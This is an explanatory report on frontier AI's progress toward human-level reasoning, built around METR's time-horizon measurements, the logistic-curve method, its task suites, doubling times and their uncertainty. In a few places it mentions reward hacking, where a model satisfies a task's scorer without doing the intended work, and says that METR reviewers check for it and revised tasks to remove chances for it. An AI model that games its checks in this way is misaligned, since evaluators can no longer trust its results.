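# How close frontier AI is to human-level reasoning, and whether it is nearing a complexity horizon

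## What would it mean to reach human-level reasoning or a complexity horizon?

Human-level reasoning usually means solving problems about as well as people do. A complexity horizon is the level of complexity beyond which a system stops succeeding. Writers on artificial intelligence use both phrases loosely. Whether an AI system has reached either one depends a good deal on which people it is compared with, what tools and how much time each gets, and what kind of complexity the writer means.

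### The systems and the tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Recent ones include versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They are built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and justified every line. The reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, dropped the two that fitted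 badly, and correctly chose the coffee bean. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A human baseline is the measured time or score of people attempting the same tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found saturation in 29. Models can match the human score and still differ measurably from one another, so matching it is not the same as saturation. Top models can also score alike without having mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" when the scores are not near the test's ceiling, and a new kind of model may later end it.

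AI performance also varies across tasks in ways that would look strange in a person. The same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at something basic, a pattern usually called "jagged". That alone makes it hard to call a system "human-level" overall.

### Human-level compared with whom?

Headlines comparing AI with people often contradict each other. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the choice of test and of people. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it reports about 70% for experts in the field and 85–88% for leading models. It also cites an evaluation of agents in which the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance, and both results can be right because the tests differ.

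Their remedy is a scale that uses the world's population as its reference group. If *p* is the share of that population that would answer a question correctly, the question's level is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). With B set to 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The weak point is *p*, because nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate it from the results of smaller groups, such as pupils who took the international PISA tests. They checked the method by predicting whole-sample results from subgroups and found low errors, which supports the method for those samples but is weaker evidence that it works for people who have never been tested.

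*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a narrower group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that roughly matches the breadth of human ability.) The framework would score people and AI systems on ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and report what share of the sample a system beats on each. People could fairly use "human-level" for a system just above the median on all ten faculties or for one at the 99th percentile on all ten, although the second would be far more capable.

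Most adults could not begin specialized work, so the natural comparison is a specialist, but specialists differ too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, relies on skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience who come to each task with little background, much as a new hire would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A fix that takes a contractor two hours would therefore take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes, so a model that matches the contractor may still fall far short of the maintainer.

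The human baseline also depends on how many people attempt each task. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline, so a model must beat the best performer rather than a typical one. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, two people worked on each task independently. The AI system did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, but neither humans nor AI were consistently ahead across all attempts. A team working together would set a still higher bar, because its members could divide the work and catch one another's mistakes.

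Comparisons with humans also depend on which tools people can use. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the system they were up against. Its "human" score therefore belongs to a person working with AI, and the comparison shows what the person adds. *TasteVal* let its experts use AI to write code but not to design experiments or interpret results, which kept the judgment human. Burnell and colleagues see a puzzle in how to treat tools, because crediting a model with whatever its tools achieve is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They recommend giving human participants the same tools as the model.

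Time works the same way, except that a model's limited resource is computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, liken a small computing budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. When they raised the limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from a typical 64,000 tokens per question to 5 million, scores rose, as they did with larger budgets on several other benchmarks. Some of that gain should be discounted because, in one of the two conditions, the software gave the model help that no exam candidate gets. It told the model whether each submission was right and let it try again up to 999 times.

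Finally, an average can hide how reliable a system is from task to task. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which researchers predict a model will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

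### Three things that people call complexity

Complexity can mean the number of dependent steps in a task. Dividing a thirty-digit number by seven on paper takes about thirty such steps, because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by the digit before. Researchers vary this kind of complexity when they give models larger and larger versions of a puzzle. With 99% accuracy at each step and no chance to correct mistakes, a chain of a hundred steps comes out right only about 37% of the time. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which models frequently failed to carry out a plan over many steps, even when they had the correct one.

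Addressing five hundred wedding invitations is the reverse case, high only in the working time a skilled person needs. It takes an afternoon or two, but no envelope depends on another and mistakes are easy to see.

METR would not count the invitations as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its model of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. So METR's version of working time includes some dependence between steps, which ordinary working time does not. The tasks in Kwa and colleagues range from about one second of human work to 30 hours. For example, picking out a particular kind of file by its name takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading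 strategies takes eight hours.

A task can be complex because it is open-ended and its result is hard to check. A letter of condolence may take ten minutes and involve few steps, but it has no answer key, and two thoughtful readers could disagree about whether it was any good. Verifiable tasks are at the other extreme, because a program can check their results quickly and automatically.

Some evidence suggests that this last kind of difficulty is separate from length. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. After controlling for length, they still found that models did worse on messier tasks. This evidence is limited because every task in the collection, messy or not, was scored automatically, and none resembled the letter.

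Writers switch between these senses without saying so. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe growth in the length of software tasks that agents can finish as growth in "complexity". Computer scientists also use the word to mean how quickly the number of operations grows as a problem gets bigger, and one argument about the limits of language models depends on this meaning.

### Moving boundary or fixed ceiling?

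"Complexity horizon" has no settled technical meaning. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, treats the time horizon as a measure of the complexity of the tasks a model can perform, and newer models extend that horizon. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of 19 models, uses "fundamental deductive horizon" to mean a limit that extra computation on an answer cannot overcome. These two uses of "horizon" suggest nearly opposite things about the future, so the ideas need separate names.

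A moving boundary is the hardest tasks that today's models can do at a stated reliability, and later models may push it outward. A fixed ceiling is a level of complexity that models would not get past with further progress of the same kind.

"Progress of the same kind" here means scaling, which takes several forms. Developers use more computation for training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this amount grows about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. Developers also do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. In math and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer, which makes this training easier to expand there than in tasks without such a check, such as writing condolence letters. Developers also let models use more computation on each answer, through longer chains of thought or repeated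 attempts. None of these forms of scaling would get past a fixed ceiling, though a different design of AI system might.

If the boundary is moving, successive generations of models should handle steadily longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report this pattern, with the 50% time horizon rising from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The growth does not come only from letting models write more before they answer. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task models can manage with no chain of thought had also doubled roughly every year. Steady growth so far does not rule out a ceiling further along, because growth could stay steady until it reaches one.

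If reasoning had a fixed ceiling, successive models would fail at the same level of complexity on a given task. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on nine kinds of task and found that performance collapsed abruptly past a threshold. The threshold differed from task to task, but the patterns were similar across models. Because these models come from one period, they may share a limit that their successors will pass, so the thresholds are evidence of a ceiling only if later generations fail at them too. The same is true of the earlier puzzle experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from researchers at Apple that made the idea of an inherent limit widely known.

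*Hallucination Stations* (2025) argues for a ceiling on theoretical grounds, using complexity in the computer scientist's sense of how many operations a task requires. The number of operations a language model performs to process a text of *N* tokens grows roughly as *N*²*d*, where *d* is the width of its internal representations. The paper argues that if a task requires more operations than that, the model will generally get it wrong, and so will any agent that uses the model. It also applies this argument to reasoning models, because each step of a chain of thought is subject to the same limit and the token allowance is far too small for many hard computations. The argument has force for a model that must work everything out in its own text, but much less for an agent that writes and runs a program, because the computer executing the program is not bound by the model's *N*²*d* limit.

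Even when models repeatedly fail at the same point, the test may be the cause. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can cause an apparent plateau. They found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a test with a small budget could hide progress between generations. Tests also run out of hard tasks. As of May 2026, METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had.

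Either reading also applies only to the kind of complexity that someone has measured. Models could complete longer and longer software projects, which would show a moving boundary in working time, yet make no progress on work whose quality nobody can check automatically. Successive generations of models could also keep failing at the four-hundredth step of a puzzle while improving at nearly everything people pay for.

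## How is task difficulty measured in human working time?

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time skilled people need to do it. It chose this measure because it wanted a single scale that would cover models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the newest frontier models. Benchmark scores are hard to compare, since a model that gets 60% on one test and 30% on another may simply have faced harder questions on the second. Most benchmarks also cover a narrow range of difficulty, so they saturate within a few years and researchers need a harder one.

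METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas benchmark designers usually look for questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, AXRP host Daniel Filan objects to Rein, one of the researchers behind the method, that time may hide this second kind of difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes a couple of minutes. An easy differential equation takes about as long for anyone who knows how to solve one, but far fewer people know how. Rein replies that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. By 2025 models could solve Olympiad math problems that very few people can, yet they still failed at chores not much harder than booking a flight. His intuition is that time comes closer to counting the actions a task requires. The data give the choice some support. When Kwa and colleagues plotted models' average success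 against the logarithm of human time, a straight line fitted well, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit).

### Choosing and timing the tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These skills are directly relevant to AI systems that speed up AI research, which METR worries about most, and they suit tasks whose results can be verified. Each task consists of written instructions, any necessary files and a scoring program. It is self-contained, so a person with the right skills can do it without knowing the history of a larger project.

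In one of the shortest tasks, which takes seconds, a tester reads four file names, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", and picks the file most likely to contain a password. In a 56-minute task, the tester uses example files to work out how to convert one data format into another, then writes a Python script to do it. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the tester gets a small language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) are in scrambled order, and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

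METR hired contractors to attempt all but the shortest tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's staff did the shortest tasks, which take only seconds, in a web app built for precise timing. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

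The contractors had the skills for the work but, as outsiders, had almost no context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that the contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Maintainers of METR's own software made some repairs much faster than contractors did. One of these repairs, writing simple comments in ten files, took the maintainers about five minutes and a contractor 93. The AI agents METR tried, which then had time horizons under 40 minutes, failed in all of roughly 30 attempts. Such consistent failure would be strange on a five-minute task but is unsurprising on a 93-minute one, so METR's scale fits an outsider's working time better than an insider's.

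When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which for two times is the square root of their product. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Some testers take far longer than others, and the geometric mean limits how much one slow attempt raises the result. In a note on its method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would increase the typical task's measured time by about 25%.

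METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation. Testers sometimes failed because they got bored, had never used a particular tool, or quit early to move on to a task that looked more likely to pay. Such failures reveal little about the task. But leaving out every failure probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because many of those tasks were completed in fewer than half of attempts, and the people who succeeded may have been the faster ones.

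Kwa and colleagues also calculated the testers' time horizon as they would a model's, counting failed attempts. The testers' 50% time horizon was around 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, for the reasons above. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model with a two-hour horizon performs as well as a professional given two hours.

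Task length is set differently for two groups of tasks. For the eight-hour research tasks, testers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. When nobody has completed a task under proper conditions, a researcher or outside expert estimates how long it would take.

### From attempts to a time horizon

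To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes back the results. Researchers adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model on the main tasks, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR now makes six independent runs at each task, while the original study made about eight. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for reward hacking, where a model satisfies a task's scorer without doing what the task intended, and rescore the runs where they find it.

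The results for one agent usually look much the same. It passes nearly all of the shortest tasks and few of the longest, with a gradual decline in between. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to that decline:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds and *t* is the task's length in minutes of human time. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. The number *a* is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds reach zero, which happens when log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) equals *a*/*b*, so the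 horizon is 2<sup>*a*/*b*</sup> minutes.

For an agent with *b* = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, *a* is about 4.14. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The log-odds are 0 at the 50% horizon, and each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so reaching 1.39 takes about 2.3 halvings. This puts the 80% horizon at about 24 minutes. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are −1.2, or a 23% chance of success.

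| Human time for the task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The slope in this example is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues found. With this slope, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the agent still completes some tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon and fails some that are one-eighth as long.

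METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so the two are not separate measurements. If a new agent improves on its predecessor only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the new agent's 80% horizon can be lower even though it does no worse on any task.

To keep similar tasks from counting too much, METR also groups them into families, such as making crosswords of various sizes, and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine crosswords counts as much as three unrelated tasks. METR calculates each agent's horizon independently of the others. The calculation does not use the model's release date, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR uses the dates only to plot the finished horizons, so the method does not build in the steady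 growth that the plot is known for.

### The link to exam scoring

The curve is a simple case of item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. If two students each get half their answers right but one had a harder test, their raw scores are equal. Item-response theory uses the whole pattern of answers to estimate which questions were hard, and gives more credit to the student who faced them. In a basic version, the log-odds of a correct answer are a slope multiplied by the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty, so a student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

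METR's formula has the same form. If *h* is the 50% horizon, then *a* equals *b* · log<sub>2</sub>(*h*), and the right-hand side becomes *b* · (log<sub>2</sub>(*h*) − log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)). The agent's ability is the logarithm of its horizon, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, whereas an exam board would infer difficulty from the test-takers' own answers. An agent's score is therefore in minutes, rather than the abstract number that item-response theory normally gives, and it does not change when METR tests other agents. Nguyen and Fithian compare this to the Lexile Framework, which similarly puts reading ability on an external scale.

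The drawback is that the formula treats any two tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by refitting METR's data with a separate difficulty for every task. Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole collection, but hardly at all among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes.

METR's standard formula also gives each agent its own slope, whereas the Rasch model, one of the simplest forms of item-response theory, uses a single slope for all agents. In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) reports that a shared slope gave better predictions on task families left out of the fit.

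### The task suites

METR's March 2025 suite combined three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied the eight-hour research problems. The third collection, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), consists of single steps, such as the password question, that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote the SWAA tasks because early models could not do anything longer. GPT-3 scored 65% on SWAA and zero on the other two collections. METR finished writing the SWAA tasks before seeing any model's attempts, to avoid choosing questions that would make the trend look stronger.

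In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in 79 families. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, that had passed its quality checks since the first study. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, changing the task itself, the estimate of human time, or both. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or opportunities for reward hacking.

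| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with timed human attempts | 6 | 5 |

The last two rows show a weakness. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but it has timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of task lengths across the whole suite rest on an expert's judgment. The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, so the figures that attract the most attention are the least based on measured human times.

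About 85% of the suite is private, to keep the tasks out of models' training data. With the new version, METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214. A horizon therefore depends on the suite as well as the model, and comparing figures from different versions of the suite can be misleading.

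Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Reading a time horizon correctly

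The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, though many people take them to mean that an agent can work alone for that long. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look things up less and often write a program in one go. Running all night doesn't give an agent an eight-hour horizon, since it may spend the night on something a person would finish in 20 minutes.

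The figure also does not apply to every kind of job. METR found similar horizons in math, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models misread what is on the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the tasks are less messy than most jobs. None involves working with other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. On the 16-point messiness scale that Kwa and colleagues used, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

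The worked example also shows that a long task is not equivalent to a series of short ones. The agent has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, so it would complete all of eight independent one-hour tasks about 3% of the time. Its predicted chance of completing a single eight-hour task is 23%. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent can notice an early mistake during a long task and go back to fix it.

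A task shorter than the horizon may still be unsuitable to hand over to AI. Models fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as the horizon, and METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. In the worked example, the curve reaches 98% at tasks that take people about 80 seconds. That figure is not very reliable, because the suite is too small to measure such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths.

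A 50% success rate is ambiguous. It could mean that an agent always solves half of all two-hour tasks and always fails the rest, or that it has an even chance on each of them. GPT-5's results near its horizon fall in between. It solved about a third of the tasks every time, about a third never, and about a third sometimes. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

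Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models when they looked at every combination of agent and task in METR's data. If the fitted curves had been right for each task and the runs independent, all of an agent's runs at a task would have had the same result in about 60% of combinations. The actual figure was 83%. Much of an agent's failure rate near its horizon therefore comes from particular tasks that it cannot do, and rerunning it on those tasks will rarely help.

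## How long are the tasks that frontier models can complete?

On METR's software tasks, the longest 50% time horizon grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That last figure is the least certain, because hardly anyone has been timed on the tasks it depends on.

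### From seconds to hours

The table gives METR's estimates for models at or near the frontier when they came out. The two middle columns show results on the March 2025 and January 2026 task suites, and comparisons between models should use results from the same suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, March 2025 suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite | 80% horizon, March 2025 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
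| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | — | — |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | — |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | about 12 hours | — |
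| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | — | about 17 hours | — |

METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on the January 2026 suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The figures in the last two rows, for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, include this correction, but the January 2026 figures for earlier models do not.

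Even so, such revisions are far too small to explain the overall growth. Task length grew by a factor of about 4,100 in six and a half years, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 137 minutes for GPT-5. That is 12 doublings, or one every six and a half months.

The figures in the table come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Models can rank differently by 80% horizon than by 50% horizon. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour and 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. GPT-5 raised the 80% record by only five minutes.

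A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, suggests why a model can have a long 50% horizon but a short 80% horizon. Grok 4 had odd failures on tasks of two seconds, two minutes and two hours. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the model does well on long tasks. The commenter thought Opus 4.5 would have had a far longer 80% horizon if it had passed every task shorter than a minute, as OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did.

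### Why METR's scale ran out at 16 hours

On May 8, 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of about 17 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate suggests that the model could do very long tasks, but it is weak evidence that the model was better than Opus 4.6.

METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate a model's 50% horizon. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and METR has to extrapolate. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take people 12 hours, and its success rate falls with task length at the same rate as in the earlier worked example (*b* = 0.6). If it passes seven, its estimated horizon is about 32 hours. If it passes eight, the estimate nearly doubles, to about 60 hours.

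METR had already written in January that its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is close to the roughly five hours METR had measured for Opus 4.5. So although the central estimate more than doubled in two and a half months, the real improvement could have been slight or very large.

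The chart also lacked horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in May 2026. METR has limited capacity and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a horizon only when the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. The longest horizon on the chart may therefore understate what the best model could do at the time.

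METR ran a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026, using five difficult tasks over ten business days (METR, 2026). Its main purpose was to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. A test like this can show how a model handles a demanding project, but five tasks are too few to estimate its time horizon dependably.

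### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on November 20, 2026. It added longer tasks, known as TH2, which were meant to extend the scale to models too capable for the January suite.

Faisal, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6. Faisal does not give a success rate, so it is unclear whether the figure is directly comparable to the 50% horizons in the table.

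Faisal also reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months across both the old and new tasks. At that rate, it would have grown from 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours by about August. Reaching a working week by November is therefore a plausible continuation of the earlier growth, with no sign that progress stopped near 16 hours, which was a limit of METR's tasks.

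Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which is the weak point of the measurement. Timing people on week-long tasks would be slow and expensive, since five people attempting one such task would take 200 hours of skilled work. If the estimates are wrong, the horizons are wrong by a similar factor. For example, if tasks rated at 40 hours actually take people 20, a 40-hour horizon should be 20 hours.

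Such an error would also distort the growth rate, because METR timed people on most of the shorter tasks. Overestimating only the new, longer ones would make the latest models look further ahead of their predecessors than they are. In the example, correcting the error would shrink the improvement over Opus 4.6 from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7, or from nearly two doublings to less than one.

The one-week figure also applies mainly to verifiable tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update included some tasks that need judgment, and that models did worse on these than on coding.

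### How quickly the horizon doubles

METR's work has produced three widely quoted doubling times, which are based on different periods and tasks. The first, about seven months, covers 2019 to 2025. The second, about four months, comes from the January 2026 suite and covers models released since 2023. The third, 3.6 months, comes from the November 2026 update and includes the newest models, although Faisal does not say which year it starts from.

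Some press reports confuse the different doubling rates. Newsroom America, for instance, describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but the original study found a rate of about four months only for its more recent models.

In January 2026, METR calculated doubling times for several periods, all ending with models from late 2025:

| Models released since | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
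|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The two figures in the top row match partly because both calculations use the same older results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since METR had no January 2026 results for those models.

In a year, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold, one that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

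The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of period. When METR moved from its March 2025 task suite to its January 2026 suite, older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, which made the trend steeper. On the March 2025 suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a 26-fold increase. On the January 2026 suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the implied doubling time drops from about 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

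This makes it harder to read the 3.6-month doubling time as a further acceleration. It equals about 110 days, which falls between the 131 days METR found for models since 2023 and the 89 days it found for models since 2024. It is safer to conclude that the horizon has recently doubled about every three to four and a half months, compared with every six to seven months over the longer period.

### How horizons differ by field

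In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons outside METR's own tasks.

Results were broadly similar across software and reasoning tasks. As of July 2025, 50% horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200 minutes on PhD-level science questions, math contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and were doubling every two to six months. This is evidence that the growth was not limited to METR's suite, although all of these tasks have answers that are easy to check.

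The much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight come from OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on ordinary computer programs and websites. These horizons were growing at a similar rate to those for software and reasoning. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind the other two.

Self-driving was improving much more slowly. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only once every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows by about half in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

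Models could answer more than half of the questions about videos roughly an hour long, but METR doubted that a time horizon was the right measure for video. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, yet the answer may depend on only a few seconds of it. In that case, the time reflects how much material there is to search more than how hard the question is.

METR found no field in which time horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially. Even in self-driving, the horizon doubles every 20 months, which is exponential growth. But large gaps between fields persist when their horizons grow at similar rates, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

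Models can be uneven even within METR's usual fields. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Opus 4.5 notes that the model did poorly on tasks of two to four hours, most of which were in cybersecurity. The commenter argues that training a model on security exercises and machine-learning code would raise its measured horizon, and points out that METR had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the progress of 2025 took place. If that is right, a longer horizon could come partly from practice in one or two fields rather than from a broader gain.

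## How uncertain are time-horizon estimates?

A time-horizon estimate for one of the newest models can easily be off by a factor of two, and by much more once the model passes most of the longest tasks. The growth over several years is more certain, because the estimates span such a wide range that large errors in single estimates barely change it.

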